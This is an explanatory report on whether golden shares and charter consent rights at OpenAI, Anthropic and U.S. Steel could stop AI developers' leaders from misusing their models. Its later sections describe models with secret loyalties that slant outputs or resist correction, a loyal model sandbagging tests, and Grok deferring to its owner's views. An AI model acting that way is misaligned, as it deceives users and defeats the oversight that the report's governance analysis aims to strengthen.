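# Can an ownership veto stop an AI developer's own leaders from misusing its models?

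## What an ownership veto is and why it is proposed for AI developers

An ownership veto is a right attached to shares that lets their holder refuse consent to certain corporate acts, such as a merger, a change of control or a sale of assets. The consent list, usually found in the company's charter, names these acts. A golden share is a single share or small special class of shares that carries such a veto, and its holder is usually a state. Governments kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatised, mostly to block unwelcome buyers.

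In 2026 a US senator, the president and the head of OpenAI each suggested public stakes in the companies that build the most capable AI models. The interest is partly financial, but it also rests on the hope that an owner can stop a company from doing harm. That depends on which actions owners can block, and the leaders of an AI developer could gain a great deal of power without selling or transferring anything.

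### Who decides what in a Delaware company

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board, rather than the owners, manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The board hires and fires the executives and oversees long-term plans. The State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way* that courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions if the directors acted carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

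By default, stockholders vote on very little. They elect directors and approve changes to the charter. Under the Delaware Code, a merger needs a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and so does a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets (*§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets*). The board and the people it appoints decide almost everything else, including which products to release, who inside the company may use a model, and for what. A stockholder who dislikes a product launch can complain, vote against the directors at the next election, or sell their shares.

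A special class of stock can change this, because the Delaware Code lets a company give different classes different rights. The investment bank Moelis & Company instead used a contract, which promised its founder that the board would not take eighteen kinds of action without his prior approval, from borrowing more than $20 million to adopting the annual budget. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) held that a contract this broad unlawfully displaced the board. He added that the founder could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter, even with a single golden share.

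The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2026, but only because the plaintiff had sued too late. It did not decide whether the provisions were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). An amendment to the Delaware Code now expressly lets companies make contracts with their stockholders despite the board's statutory role. Anyone who wants a lasting veto would probably still do better to put it in the charter. Laster thought it unclear whether even a charter could require a board to get one stockholder's approval before taking the first step toward a merger, but he thought a properly drafted charter could require a separate class vote on the merger itself.

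### How a veto works, and what a court does when a company ignores it

Suppose a developer wants to sell its data centres to a rival, and a foundation holds a golden share that covers large asset sales. The sale is a transaction, a legal act that moves ownership, control or assets from one party to another. The proposal to sell is the trigger, the event that brings a right or duty into force. The company's lawyers find the sale on the consent list and send the foundation a notice with the terms. The foundation can then agree, refuse or set conditions. The company may not sell the data centres until the foundation agrees.

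The company's own people decide whether the list covers a plan, and the holder becomes involved only when it receives the notice. If the holder refuses, the company can drop the plan, change it so the list no longer covers it, or go ahead and risk a lawsuit.

A long dispute between ION Geophysical, a Texas energy-technology company, and Fletcher International, a Bermuda hedge fund, shows how the last two options can turn out. Fletcher held preferred stock with a right to consent whenever an ION subsidiary issued a security, as Chancellor Strine (2013) recounted in *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corporation*. In October 2009 ION, short of cash, announced a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company. The Bank of China lent $40 million to fund ION until the deal closed, and an ION subsidiary issued the bank a convertible note for $10 million of the loan without Fletcher's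 consent.

Fletcher sued about a month after the announcement. In March 2010 the court found a breach likely but refused a preliminary injunction, an early order to stop the deal, because of the balance of hardships, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Preferred Stockholder Consent Rights* (2010). The joint venture closed the next day. The court confirmed the breach that May, and in December 2013 Strine set the damages by estimating what the two sides would have agreed to in the negotiation that ION had skipped. Fletcher said it would have held out for $78 million. Strine awarded $300,000, or 0.75 percent of the loan, which was three times the rate ION's banks had received for their own consent. Potter Anderson's *Fletcher Int'l., Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corp*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, adds that the deal had benefited Fletcher, which bought more ION stock after the announcement.

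So a court can stop the act, declare a breach, or put a price on the missing consent. Courts often stop acts that violate a charter, though not always, as Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Limits Remedy For Charter Breach* observes. A foundation or government that held a veto for safety's sake would have a better argument for an injunction than a hedge fund did, because it would not be selling its consent and money would be a poor substitute. It would still have to learn of the act in time to stop it. Fletcher could sue within weeks because ION had announced the deal. Earlier that year, Fletcher had suspected a different breach and demanded to inspect the company's records, but ION refused, and Fletcher had to go to court over that too.

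ION also defeated one of Fletcher's claims because of how it had structured the joint venture. It created a subsidiary, took all of the subsidiary's stock, and then sold 51 percent of that stock to the Chinese side. Fletcher's consent right covered sales by a subsidiary, but the seller here was ION, the parent. In 2011 the court dismissed Fletcher's claim and held that it did not matter whether ION had arranged the deal this way on purpose, according to Potter Anderson's *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. Ion Geophysical Corp., et al*. Delaware courts read the consent rights of preferred stock strictly, so a judge will not add an act that the drafters left off the list.

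### How a veto differs from a board seat and from a passive stake

A right to appoint directors gives its holder a different kind of influence. A director can raise new subjects, question the executives, ask for documents and vote to replace the chief executive. A veto alone gives its holder none of these powers. Delaware law also expects directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether senior managers follow the company's legal-compliance policies. But directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders as a body, whoever put them forward, and one director among eleven can lose every vote. A veto holder owes the company no such general duty, and no majority can outvote it on a listed act.

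A passive stake can make its holder very rich but gives them no say in the company's decisions. Tech Policy Press describes how governments could take small non-voting holdings in AI firms that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or energy support, and pay the returns into a public AI fund.

All of these rights developed in response to common investor concerns about dilution, bad mergers and insiders who sell the company for too little. AI developers raise a further concern, leadership misuse, which is the use of a developer's models by its own senior people to gain power or advantage they have no right to. For example, a chief executive might order staff to run a model, with its safeguards removed, to find compromising facts about a regulator. The company already owns the model and controls the computers, so this involves no transfer of assets. Some conduct of this kind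 is already unlawful. The duty of loyalty, for instance, forbids directors to profit from confidential company information. But a stockholder can sue only over a breach that has been discovered.

An ownership veto differs from two other tools, monitoring and affirmative mandates. Monitoring is continuing observation of what a developer does by someone its leaders do not control, such as an outside inspector who reads the logs of internal model use every week. An affirmative mandate is a duty to do something, such as report, test, share or seek approval, whether or not a transaction occurs. For example, a rule could require a developer to describe its most capable internal model to a public agency every quarter. The company's leaders could not avoid this duty by making no deals, because it would fall due on set dates.

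### Who now wants public ownership to act as a check

The federal government now often takes stakes in companies. It took a golden share in U.S. Steel as part of approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel (American Action Forum, *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*), and by November 2026 it owned stakes in 40 companies (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). President Trump has said he wants the public to become a partner in AI companies too. As of June, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one (Fortune, 2026).

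Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has made a much more specific proposal. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including chip and data-centre businesses as well as model developers. Each company would double the number of shares in every class and give the new ones to the government, which would then own half of each class. Sanders's office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay every American more than $1,000 a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

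Sanders wants the plan to give the public a veto as well as money. He told reporters that he wanted to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no," according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The veto would come from the size of the public's stake, since the bill has no list of decisions that need its consent. A merger or a sale of the whole business needs more than half of the outstanding votes, so a holder of exactly half can block either one by withholding its votes.

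A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and elect as many directors as the stake allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's financial interests without fear of being sued, an unusual freedom under corporate law. They would be the U.S. Senate bill's best means of oversight, because directors can ask questions. The bill offers little else to an overseer. Large customers would report their AI purchases to the tax authorities and the commission would publish its votes, but no clause lets the commission inspect a company or requires a developer to disclose how its own people use its models.

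BillTrack50 (2026) records no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It had no cosponsors then, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

Altman's own proposal is smaller. In July 2026 he was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, an Engadget article that cites the Financial Times. Five percent of the ordinary votes could not block a decision unless the other stockholders were almost evenly split. The stake would carry a veto only if the terms of the shares included one, and a single share with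 those terms would work just as well.

In the Lawfare article *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) frames the choice similarly, asking which ownership mechanisms redistribute the economic gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) recommends pursuing the two goals separately, partly because a government that depends on a company's profits may become reluctant to restrain it.

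Even a well-intentioned owner with half the votes has less power than the word "control" suggests, because it can only block proposals that are put to a vote. It can defeat a merger, and if it has half the board seats, its directors can deadlock a resolution. But a chief executive who uses a model against a regulator doesn't need a shareholder vote or a board resolution, and has every reason to keep it secret. A veto may therefore do little to prevent such misuse.

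## Which acts a veto covers, read from real charters

The holder of a veto can refuse only the acts on the consent list, so the right's value depends mostly on how lawyers worded that list. Five questions help in reading one: what act triggers the clause, who holds the right, how the holder learns that the act is coming, how long the holder then has to respond, and what happens if the company goes ahead anyway. The last four matter even when the clause covers the act. Fletcher's consent right covered ION's note, for example, but failed to stop the deal.

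Three existing rights cover very different acts. The OpenAI Foundation can veto a short list of corporate acts. A trust at Anthropic receives notice of certain acts and elects most of the board. The president of the United States can stop U.S. Steel's owner from closing a mill.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. The business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation's control comes from its Class N common stock, which lets it appoint the company's directors and refuse consent to six kinds of act. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI listed these acts in a memorandum of understanding when the company restructured that October.

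Three of the six protect the foundation's own power. The company needs approval to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create or issue other stock that votes on directors, although it may still authorise more Class B stock and use it to pay for acquisitions. Finally, it needs approval to change its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately, "including by way of merger or otherwise". That phrase closes an old gap, because Delaware courts have let companies strip preferred stockholders of their rights through a merger when the charter guarded only against amendments.

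Two more items protect documents: the article of the charter that states the company's mission, and its Corporate Governance Guidelines. Suppose the guidelines barred executives from using unreleased models for personal ends. The foundation could stop the company from deleting that rule, but it could not use its veto against an executive who broke it, because breaking a rule does not amend it. A company can also stray far from its mission without amending the article that states it.

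The remaining item requires the company to get approval for "any Deemed Liquidation Event or any sale of material assets". "Deemed liquidation event" is a venture-capital term for a deal that cashes investors out as if the company had wound up. The memorandum leaves the definition to other documents. In the model charter of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, the term covers mergers in which the existing stockholders lose their majority, and a sale, lease or exclusive licence of all or substantially all of the assets.

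"Material assets" is a lower bar than the "substantially all" in Delaware's default rule, so the foundation has a say over smaller sales than an ordinary stockholder would. But the company measures materiality against the whole group, so a data centre that would be a major asset for most companies may not be material for OpenAI. The wording is also narrower than the default rule in one respect, because Delaware's statute covers leases and exchanges as well as sales.

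The company needs the foundation's approval before it signs a definitive agreement or, if it skipped that step, before closing. This timing helps the foundation because a refusal before signing is much less disruptive than one after the other side has lent money or moved staff. The company can hold earlier talks, agree to exclusivity periods and sign non-binding letters of intent without approval.

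The foundation should hear about a large deal early, because the company must ask for its written approval and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The drawback of this overlap is that people who back a deal at the company may later vote on it at the foundation.

The memorandum sets no deadline for the foundation's answer, and since approval has to be in writing, silence amounts to a refusal. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The 21 days do not begin if the notice omits material facts. The notice gives the attorney general time to investigate, and to go to court if necessary, but no veto. A sale of material assets that does not change control needs the foundation's approval but not this notice.

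If the company ignored the list, the foundation could sue or replace the directors. How much a lawsuit would achieve depends on the act. Delaware courts have treated stock issued in breach of a company's charter as void, which makes an unauthorised share issue fairly easy to undo. A sale of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, would be much harder to reverse. Unlike a data centre, weights can be copied, so nobody could be sure that a buyer who returned them had not kept a copy.

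None of the six items on the consent list mentions training a model, releasing one or using one inside the company. The foundation's safety committee can halt releases, but that power comes from a separate arrangement.

### Anthropic's Class T stock

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds its Class T stock. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees' main rights were to elect a growing share of the board and to receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Trustees who learn of a bad deal can therefore object and replace directors, but the published description gives the trust no right to block the deal.

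*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the charter in force shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing required advance notice when the company transferred a sufficiently capable model or when a majority of its shares changed hands. The mention of a model is unusual. Most consent lists use general words such as "assets", which leave it unclear whether a copy of software counts.

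*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes an earlier version of the charter, which gave the trust five calendar days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes. If a weekend fell in the middle, the trust would have only three working days to read the terms, meet, and, if necessary, remove directors. The blog's author would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent rather than 50, but didn't know how much that would burden the company.

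The trustees also have a broad right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design. The company may withhold material for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable effort. For leadership misuse, this right matters more than the notice because a trustee could ask how executives use internal models even when no deal is pending. But a trustee would first have to think to ask, and the answer would come from the company.

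Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November listing, sets out the present votes. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven) but has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. On those matters, a single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes. The share belongs to a company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, and its votes also decide who fills the other three board seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A stockholders.

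With these numbers, the trust's directors could refuse a merger at the board stage, and the founders could refuse it in the stockholder vote. So the clearest ownership veto at Anthropic belongs to the company's own leaders, the people a safeguard against leadership misuse would have to restrain. The veto still offers some protection against an outside buyer, who could not take over the company without the leaders' agreement.

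The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. In early October 2026, loops noted, one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Stockholders may also be able to change the trust's powers. Under the 2024 charter, such a change would by now have needed 85 percent of the general votes, or large majorities of several separate groups of stockholders, plus three quarters of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Assessing a right like this therefore requires reading the latest charter and checking who can change it.

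On product decisions, Popular AI notes that the prospectus expressly excludes day-to-day management and strategy from the trust's authority. Even the decision to release a dangerous model is not clearly assigned to anyone. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to leave that decision to the board.

### U.S. Steel's Class G share

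The golden share in U.S. Steel shows that a veto can reach well into daily operations. Nippon Steel accepted ten limits when it bought the company in 2025, and Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) summarises the main ones. Nippon may not close, idle or sell the Granite City works in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other U.S. Steel production site before June 18, 2035, except for temporary idling and events beyond its control. The U.S. government has already invoked its rights over Granite City.

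Several of the other limits would be unusual in a list written for investors. Nippon may not cut, waive or delay planned capital spending on its own authority. It may not sell any steel product on the spot market for less than 85 percent of that product's six-month average price. It may not materially change where it buys raw materials and steel, and it must keep the company's name and Pittsburgh headquarters. Nippon must also invest $10.8 billion by 2028, which is a requirement rather than a veto.

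A court could check the price rule with a spreadsheet, but the sourcing rule depends on the word "material" and has an exception for changes that benefit the company or its operations. A manager can claim that nearly any change does so, which means the exception could exempt most of the changes the rule is meant to cover.

In a letter to the company, Trump (2025) says he holds the Class G share as president. He named an under secretary of commerce to exercise the consent rights and appointed another Commerce Department official as a director. The director can hear of plans before they become public. The government would probably find out about a steel mill closure even without the director, because the workers, the union and the local newspaper would notice. If Nippon broke the terms, the government could sue, and a breach of the national security agreement behind the share can also bring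 federal penalties.

The table compares the three rights.

| Right | What triggers it | Who holds it | How the holder learns | Time to respond | What can follow a breach | Does any item cover internal use of a product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Class N (consent) | Sale of the company or of material assets; changes to the mission, governance guidelines, director-voting stock or Class N rights | OpenAI Foundation | Company requests written approval; shared directors | No deadline; silence means no | Lawsuit; removal of directors | No |
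| Anthropic, Class T (notice) | Includes transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of shares (charter before the listing) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice; right to request information | Five calendar days for a transfer of half the votes (2024 charter) | Lawsuit over the missing notice; removal of the trust's directors | No |
| U.S. Steel, Class G (consent) | Closing, idling or selling plants; reduced investment; low prices; new sourcing; new name or headquarters | The US president, through an official | One appointed director; closures are also visible | No period in Argus Media's summary; closure limits end in 2027 and 2035 | Lawsuit; federal penalties | No, but it covers how the company runs its own plants |

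### Deals that move control without a sale or a merger

Even for transactions, ordinary consent lists have gaps. Suppose OpenAI kept legal title to the weights of its best model but gave one partner the sole right to run them for ten years. The foundation could argue that this was effectively a sale, because the partner would have most of the commercial benefits of a buyer. It would have some support from patent law, where courts treat a licence of all the substantial rights as a transfer of ownership. The company would reply that the charter's drafters would have listed exclusive licences if they had meant to cover them. The company might well win in a Delaware court, unless the licence amounted to a deemed liquidation event. Anthropic's clause about transferring a capable model comes closer to covering this case, but much would still depend on how the charter defined a transfer.

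A licence-and-hire deal is harder for a veto to cover, because the buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its leaders and best engineers without buying the company. In July 2025 Google did this with Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, a co-founder and part of the research team, but took no stake in the company. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from the chip designer Groq, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired Groq's founder and president. Groq carried on as an independent company with a new chief executive.

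A foundation holding OpenAI's consent list at either company probably could not have vetoed the deal. No merger took place, no shares changed hands, and the deal is hard to call a sale of assets, because the licence was non-exclusive and the company still owned its technology and could license it to others. Employees may resign whenever they like, and California, where both companies had their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that would keep them from joining a competitor. The foundation would have kept its veto, but over a company that had lost the people who made it valuable. At Windsurf, the veto would have applied three days later, when the rest of the company agreed to sell itself to another start-up, Cognition.

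Contracts with a leader's other companies can move capability less visibly. For example, the chief executive of an AI developer might also own a drug-discovery company. The developer could sign an ordinary service contract that gives this company a model six months before anyone else, at the list price or for free. No asset leaves the developer. Delaware law has rules on conflicts of interest, and a court may scrutinize such a contract, but approval by well-informed directors with no stake in it will usually protect it. Those directors don't have to ask a golden shareholder.

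Voting power can also change hands without a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities. A clause that counts only share ownership would miss such an arrangement.

Long commitments to buy computing power raise a different problem, because the developer is the buyer. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus shows $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at about $800 billion, roughly six times the $131 billion it has on hand. A company that owes this much needs revenue, and its creditors and suppliers gain influence over how the company earns it. For example, Rijo reports that Google can tie $30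 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

If funding depends on a revenue target, a developer that held back a model for safety reasons might miss the target and lose money it needed for chips. The funder could create this pressure without a board seat or a veto. A consent list that covers only sales and mergers would not apply to the funding contract. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing shows who can pause a release, but urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

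### Wording that would catch more

A drafter can close many of these gaps by describing what the other side gains rather than naming the type of deal. Instead of "sale of material assets", the list could cover any arrangement that lets someone outside the company run, copy or modify the weights of a covered model on their own computers, or use the company's training methods. This would include both exclusive and non-exclusive licences. The charter would then have to define a covered model, perhaps as any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, or as the company's three most capable models at the time.

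To cover licence-and-hire deals, a veto needs a clause that links the licence to the hiring. The company cannot forbid its staff to leave, but it can promise to get the veto holder's consent before licensing technology to, taking money from or waiving legal claims against any firm that has hired the company's chief executive or a tenth of its research staff within the past six months. Google's deal with Windsurf would probably have needed consent under such a clause, if the clause also covered hiring agreed at the same time as the licence.

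To address leaders' outside interests, the veto list could cover any arrangement between the developer and a business in which a director or senior executive holds a post or more than 5 percent of the shares. Arrangements on terms open to every customer would be exempt. The clause should apply whether or not money changes hands, because a dollar threshold would miss free early access to a model.

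Size is also a poor trigger for a veto over compute contracts, though for a different reason. A large developer routinely signs enormous ones, and a foundation that had to approve each of them would in effect be running the company's purchasing. The veto would work better if it covered contracts with particular terms, such as a supplier's right to influence which models the company trains or releases, or funding that shrinks if revenue falls.

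Finally, the list needs a clause against avoiding the veto. Wording that covered "the company and its affiliates, in one step or several related steps" would have dealt with ION's use of its parent company as the seller. It could also cover a deal split into a licence one month, a round of resignations the next and a sale of what is left in the third.

### What the wider wording costs

Every act added to the veto list slows the company down, even when it is doing nothing wrong. Suppose a developer signs 500 agreements a year that let customers run a covered model on their own machines. If each takes a lawyer two hours to review, the foundation needs about 1,000 hours, half of one person's working year, which it could easily afford. The delay does more harm. If the foundation has 21 days to answer each request, 500 customers wait up to three weeks, and some will buy from a competitor.

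The drafter can reduce this burden by requiring consent for a few acts and only notice for many others. Standard contracts below a certain size might need neither. The charter could also treat silence as consent after ten days, which protects the company from a slow or overworked foundation but gives it a reason to send its most awkward request along with many others just before a holiday. For the most capable models, it would be safer to treat silence as a refusal, as OpenAI's list does, and accept some delay.

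A longer list of acts that need the holder's consent also gives the holder more to bargain with. A government, for example, might trade its consent for a factory in a particular state or another favour unrelated to safety.

Vague words such as "affiliate", "related steps" and "influence" catch more deals, but neither side can be sure in advance what they cover, and a strict court may read them more narrowly than the drafter hoped. Numbers are clearer where they fit, as in U.S. Steel's price rule, although a company can then stop just short of the number. Where numbers don't fit, the charter could let either side take a dispute over meaning to a named arbitrator, who must answer within a week while the deal waits. That would be much faster than the four years ION and Fletcher spent in court.

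A drafter could go further and add an operating act to the list, as the U.S. government did with closing steel mills. An AI developer might need consent to run an unrestricted model (a version without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests) for any purpose other than testing. The veto would then cover the misuse itself, but the foundation would have trouble finding out about violations, because it would rely on the people it was meant to restrain to request consent. Closing a mill takes months and thousands of people see it happen, whereas a few employees can start an unrestricted model in minutes, without needing another company to sign a contract and without any outsider noticing.

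## How leaders could gain power without any transaction

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how even short periods of using an unrestricted model could add up to a threat. They start from the old observation that dictators stay in power only while soldiers, officials and workers go along with them. Anyone with an illegal plan needs helpers, who can refuse, stall or call a journalist, and AI that does the helpers' work removes this check.

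Their report covers the extreme case, in which a small group takes over a country. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and in April 2025 they thought existing systems fell far short of that. But they name the leaders of AI projects among the most likely culprits, and they expect the most plausible attempts to begin with someone whose aims are much smaller than taking over a country. A chief executive who wants to get rid of one troublesome regulator would fit that description, and could do it with far less capable AI.

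### Private use of the best models

Developers keep unrestricted models partly so that researchers can find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. A leader could use one for private ends, such as working out which members of a legislative committee are open to pressure and drafting the message most likely to win each of them over. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The leader could also have the model pick shares to trade or break into a competitor's email.

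A leader would have far more labour available than any human staff could provide. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI became as efficient as the brain, those chips could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers. A leader who diverted a thousandth of the lowest figure would have 1,000 assistants working around the clock. Control over chips would also let a leader get better answers by using more computation per question. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 20 percent on a mathematics competition with little computation per question and about 80 percent with a lot.

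For now, a leader would need others to open the account, assign the chips and, if the leader wants no record, switch off the logging. They could object, but a chief executive can offer respectable reasons, such as productivity or legal risk. Davidson and colleagues think employees would find this hard to prevent.

Fewer people are now in a position to notice leaders misusing a model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, describes how developers are passing their research work to AI agents, which removes potential witnesses below the leadership. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read at most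 about one in every million records. Leaders keep their authority, because senior staff still make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model.

Most traces of the misuse would be on the company's own computers: a change in account permissions, the leader's instructions, the model's replies and a record of the chips it used. Outsiders might see only a profitable trade or a legislator's change of mind, and neither would indicate that a model was involved.

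None of the usual consent items applies, because the company has not sold anything, issued stock or amended its charter. The leader's share trades are transactions, but the leader makes them with private money, and a consent list covers only the company's own actions. Hacking is a crime, and the duty of loyalty covers some of the leader's other conduct, but the veto adds nothing to those rules.

### Internal deployment that outsiders don't know about

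A leader can gain more from a model if nobody outside the company knows it exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most models go through this stage. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, internal for more than a year. An Anthropic employee has said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Nothing suggests that anyone misused these models, and OpenAI used the early Voice Engine for safety research.

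Stix and colleagues worry that some future models might never be released. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and selling it would give competitors the same help. Models kept inside the company would probably undergo less testing. They might also have weaker safeguards, because safeguards can make a model less useful and the company's reputation is less at stake when only its staff use the model. Some could have access to the company's code and chips, and even to the training of their successors. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly speculating, since companies publish so little about internal use.

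Keeping a model secret requires many people to stay quiet, because engineers train, run and fix it, and hundreds of employees may use it. One of them may talk, as the Anthropic employee did. A leader's use of the model is much easier to hide, because only the staff who set up the leader's account need to know about it.

The traces include training records, internal approvals and a large bill for computing power. Test results would help an outsider who obtained them, but Davidson and colleagues describe how a leader could instruct a loyal model to deliberately underperform on tests.

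Neither OpenAI's Class N list nor Anthropic's clause about transferring a capable model would apply if leaders used a model that never left the company. A company could keep its best system in-house for years and truthfully tell its veto holder that it had no transactions to report.

### Models with a secret loyalty

A leader can also hide something in a model that everyone knows exists. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn about secret loyalties, which are undisclosed dispositions, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government, a company or a single executive.

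*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper, sorts these loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has in acting on them. In a simple case, a password makes the model put one particular flaw into a program. In the most ambitious case, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and works out how to exploit them. Suppose ministries in ten countries use a developer's model to summarise policy options. A model loyal to the chief executive might leave the best argument for regulating the company out of one summary in five, and each of those summaries would look like ordinary, slightly careless work.

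In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training took so much technical work. Researchers have since trained narrow secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI agents are also taking over the technical work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August 2026.

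*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that an attacker will wait until AI can do AI research and then tell an automated researcher to train a secret loyalty into a model. Senior executives are unusually well placed to give that order. They have access to the training systems and the unrestricted models, they can get around monitoring, and their jobs will be among the last to be automated. Each generation of models could then train the loyalty into the next without further orders.

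The attempt could still fail. Later training might remove the loyalty unless the attacker had also taught the model to resist correction. The model might also learn a broader lesson than the attacker intended. For example, a model trained to favour one dictator's views might begin to praise dictators in general, which would expose the attempt. According to the post, experiments so far show little sign of this second problem.

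A leader who used an automated researcher to train a model to be loyal to them might need no human help. The most useful evidence would be the leader's typed instructions and the altered training data, because the loyalty can be very hard to detect in the finished model.

No consent item applies here either. Changing how a model behaves does not amend the charter, and supplying it to a ministry is an ordinary sale of a service. A more broadly worded item could require consent before a customer runs the weights on its own computers, but both the contract and the model would look normal to the veto holder.

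### What happened with Grok

The best-known real case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving an opinion (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025). Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt in *Grok*, a post on his programming blog. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel".

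When Willison asked instead which side one *should* support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. Another user saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

The evidence suggests that nobody at xAI had told Grok to do this. Grok readily printed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot, and the prompt did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about its maker and the maker's owner, so it searched for the owner's views when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also said the behaviour was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on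 a fix to the model itself.

The case shows that a widely used model can defer to its owner without any written instruction to do so. It does not show that anyone intended this, and without evidence of intent the behaviour does not meet the definition. The lack of an instruction in the system prompt does not rule out intent, because training also shapes what a model does, and xAI had an interest in the innocent explanation. Still, Grok showed its searches to users, which someone planting a secret loyalty would have tried to prevent.

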